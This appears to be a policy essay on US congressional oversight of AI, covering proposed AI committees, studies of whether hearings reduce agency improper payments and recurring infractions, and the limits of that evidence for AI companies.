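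Not every new committee would add much capacity. In its letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office asks for a committee with "power and resources", which would add capacity, and for a "constant spotlight on AI", which is attention. It does not specify a budget or number of staff. A committee with borrowed staff and no power to send bills to the floor would increase the number of hearings but change little else. A sensible rule is to count a committee as capacity only from the day it has its own budget and staff, and to record the size of both.

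A new AI committee could reduce expertise in other offices. In September, one senior Democrat supported creating one because it would spare other members' staff from learning about AI. If those offices then hire fewer people who understand the subject, total expertise could fall even as the committee grows.

Hearings will probably increase in 2027 whatever happens to these proposals. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* cites research on inquiries from 1898 to 2014, which found that committees investigated the executive branch more aggressively when the House majority and the president came from different parties. That will be the case from January. Hendrix and Jackson's running list of planned investigations records what members said they would pursue before they had the power to investigate. Many of the subjects have little to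 do with frontier AI risk. In November, for example, Hakeem Jeffries promised an inquiry into alleged malfeasance at the chip company Nvidia and abuse of power at the Commerce Department.

An agency's design also affects how much attention it gets. *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* (Feinstein 2019) found, using data on oversight hearings, that agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation receive more attention from Congress. If Congress wrote the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and gave it a Senate-confirmed head, more hearings on AI might follow. Those hearings would then be a result of the new capacity, much as committee reports result from pending bills.

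### Do hearings change how agencies behave?

Staff capacity would matter less if hearings worked well on their own. The strongest study of whether they do, Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (2025), examines improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Members of both parties want fewer of them, and auditors measure them in dollars, so researchers can compare agencies on one scale.

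Ban and Hill collected improper payment rates for fiscal years 2000 to 2021 and matched them to hearings on the subject. Their model is:

$$R_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta H_{i,t} + \gamma S_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

*R* is the improper payment rate of agency *i* in year *t*. *H* is 1 if a witness from the agency testified that year, and *S* is the number of years since its last such hearing. α removes lasting differences between agencies, and δ removes the effect of anything that affected all of them in the same year, such as a new law. The coefficient γ is the change in the rate with each year after a hearing.

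After a hearing, the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points per year in the comparison of agencies and by about 0.17 points per year in the comparison of individual programmes. At the faster of these rates, a programme at the 2021 average of 5.9% would still be at about 5% five years later. The average had risen from 4.0% in 2005, despite about 80 hearings and five laws.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. A version of the model that allowed a single drop instead of a gradual decline estimated a fall of about 1.5 points. At the rate in the gradual estimate, a fall that large would take nine to fifteen years. Another method, which avoids comparing newly questioned agencies with ones that had already testified, found no substantial effect, though with wide margins of error. However, earlier changes in the payment rate did not predict which agencies committees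 called, so the result probably isn't due to committees picking agencies that were about to improve.

They found that neither the number of agency witnesses nor the length of the hearings clearly changed the effect, so a larger count of words or witnesses may not mean more influence. They also found that measured rates tended to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies started to look harder for errors. Similarly, an AI company that improves its monitoring after a hearing may report more incidents before its models become any safer.

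Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found a larger effect using a broader measure. Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies, called infractions, from inspectors general, the GAO and newspaper editorials, and recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year and whether it recurred the next year. Infractions that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not.

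Feinstein also describes the result as a change in agency behaviour for 18.5% of infractions, which would be a larger effect than an 18.5% relative fall in recurrence. On average, 239 of 656 infractions a year recurred, or 36%. A relative fall of 18.5% would reduce that rate to about 30%, while a fall of 18.5 percentage points would reduce it to about 18%. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent about 47 recurrences a year, which is closer to the smaller effect.

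The measure can also mislead, because a criticism can disappear from editorials and audit reports when the writers move on, even if the agency has fixed nothing. Ban and Hill's outcome is narrower but harder to misinterpret.

Hearings may also reduce oversight capacity. *Congress as Manager*, a study of hearings from 1999 to 2011, asks whether congressional oversight affects employees' sense of autonomy and job satisfaction, and argues that the direction of any effect should depend on the oversight's content and tone. A run of hostile hearings could make hiring harder for a small AI institute that competes with rich companies for staff.

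### How far this applies to AI companies

Both studies concern government agencies, and Congress has powers over agencies that it lacks over companies. It sets their budgets and legal powers, and the Senate confirms many of their leaders. Feinstein argues that hearings work because they carry an implicit threat of legislation if the agency does not change. Members of Congress can also threaten AI developers with legislation, but Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the end of 2025, so developers had reason to doubt the threat.

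Feinstein describes a case that shows how hearings can affect private firms through a regulator. In 2000 the public learned that failed Firestone tyres had caused more than 100 deaths. Congress gave the road safety agency until mid-2002 to build a system for collecting accident data from manufacturers. The agency was slow, and in 2002 members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing. The agency finished the first phase of the system nine months later, and two years after that it ordered the first recall based on the data.

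The hearing followed a law that set a deadline, and the committee questioned an agency that already had power over the manufacturers. Congressional committees that question AI developers have had neither such a law nor such an agency. They can embarrass a company or subpoena its documents, but they cannot order an agency to enforce duties that don't exist. SB 53 puts California's legislators in a position closer to the tyre case, since they could question state officials about how they handle the incident reports the law requires.

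The effect on developers would also be harder to measure. Nearly everyone in Congress wants fewer improper payments, but members disagree about what they want from AI companies, and no single rate sums up how safely a company behaves. A researcher could instead track dated actions, such as publishing a safety plan, giving a government institute access to a model before release, or reporting an incident. The researcher could then check whether companies' actions changed after their executives testified, using companies that committees did not call as a comparison.

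Even that would leave few cases, since only a handful of companies build frontier models and the same ones testify repeatedly. Promises made at the hearing shouldn't count as changed behaviour. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Australian members that the company's response to the Medicare breach had not been good enough. That admission was evidence of pressure, but evidence of changed behaviour would have to come later, for instance from how quickly the company tells the next government whose system its agents enter.
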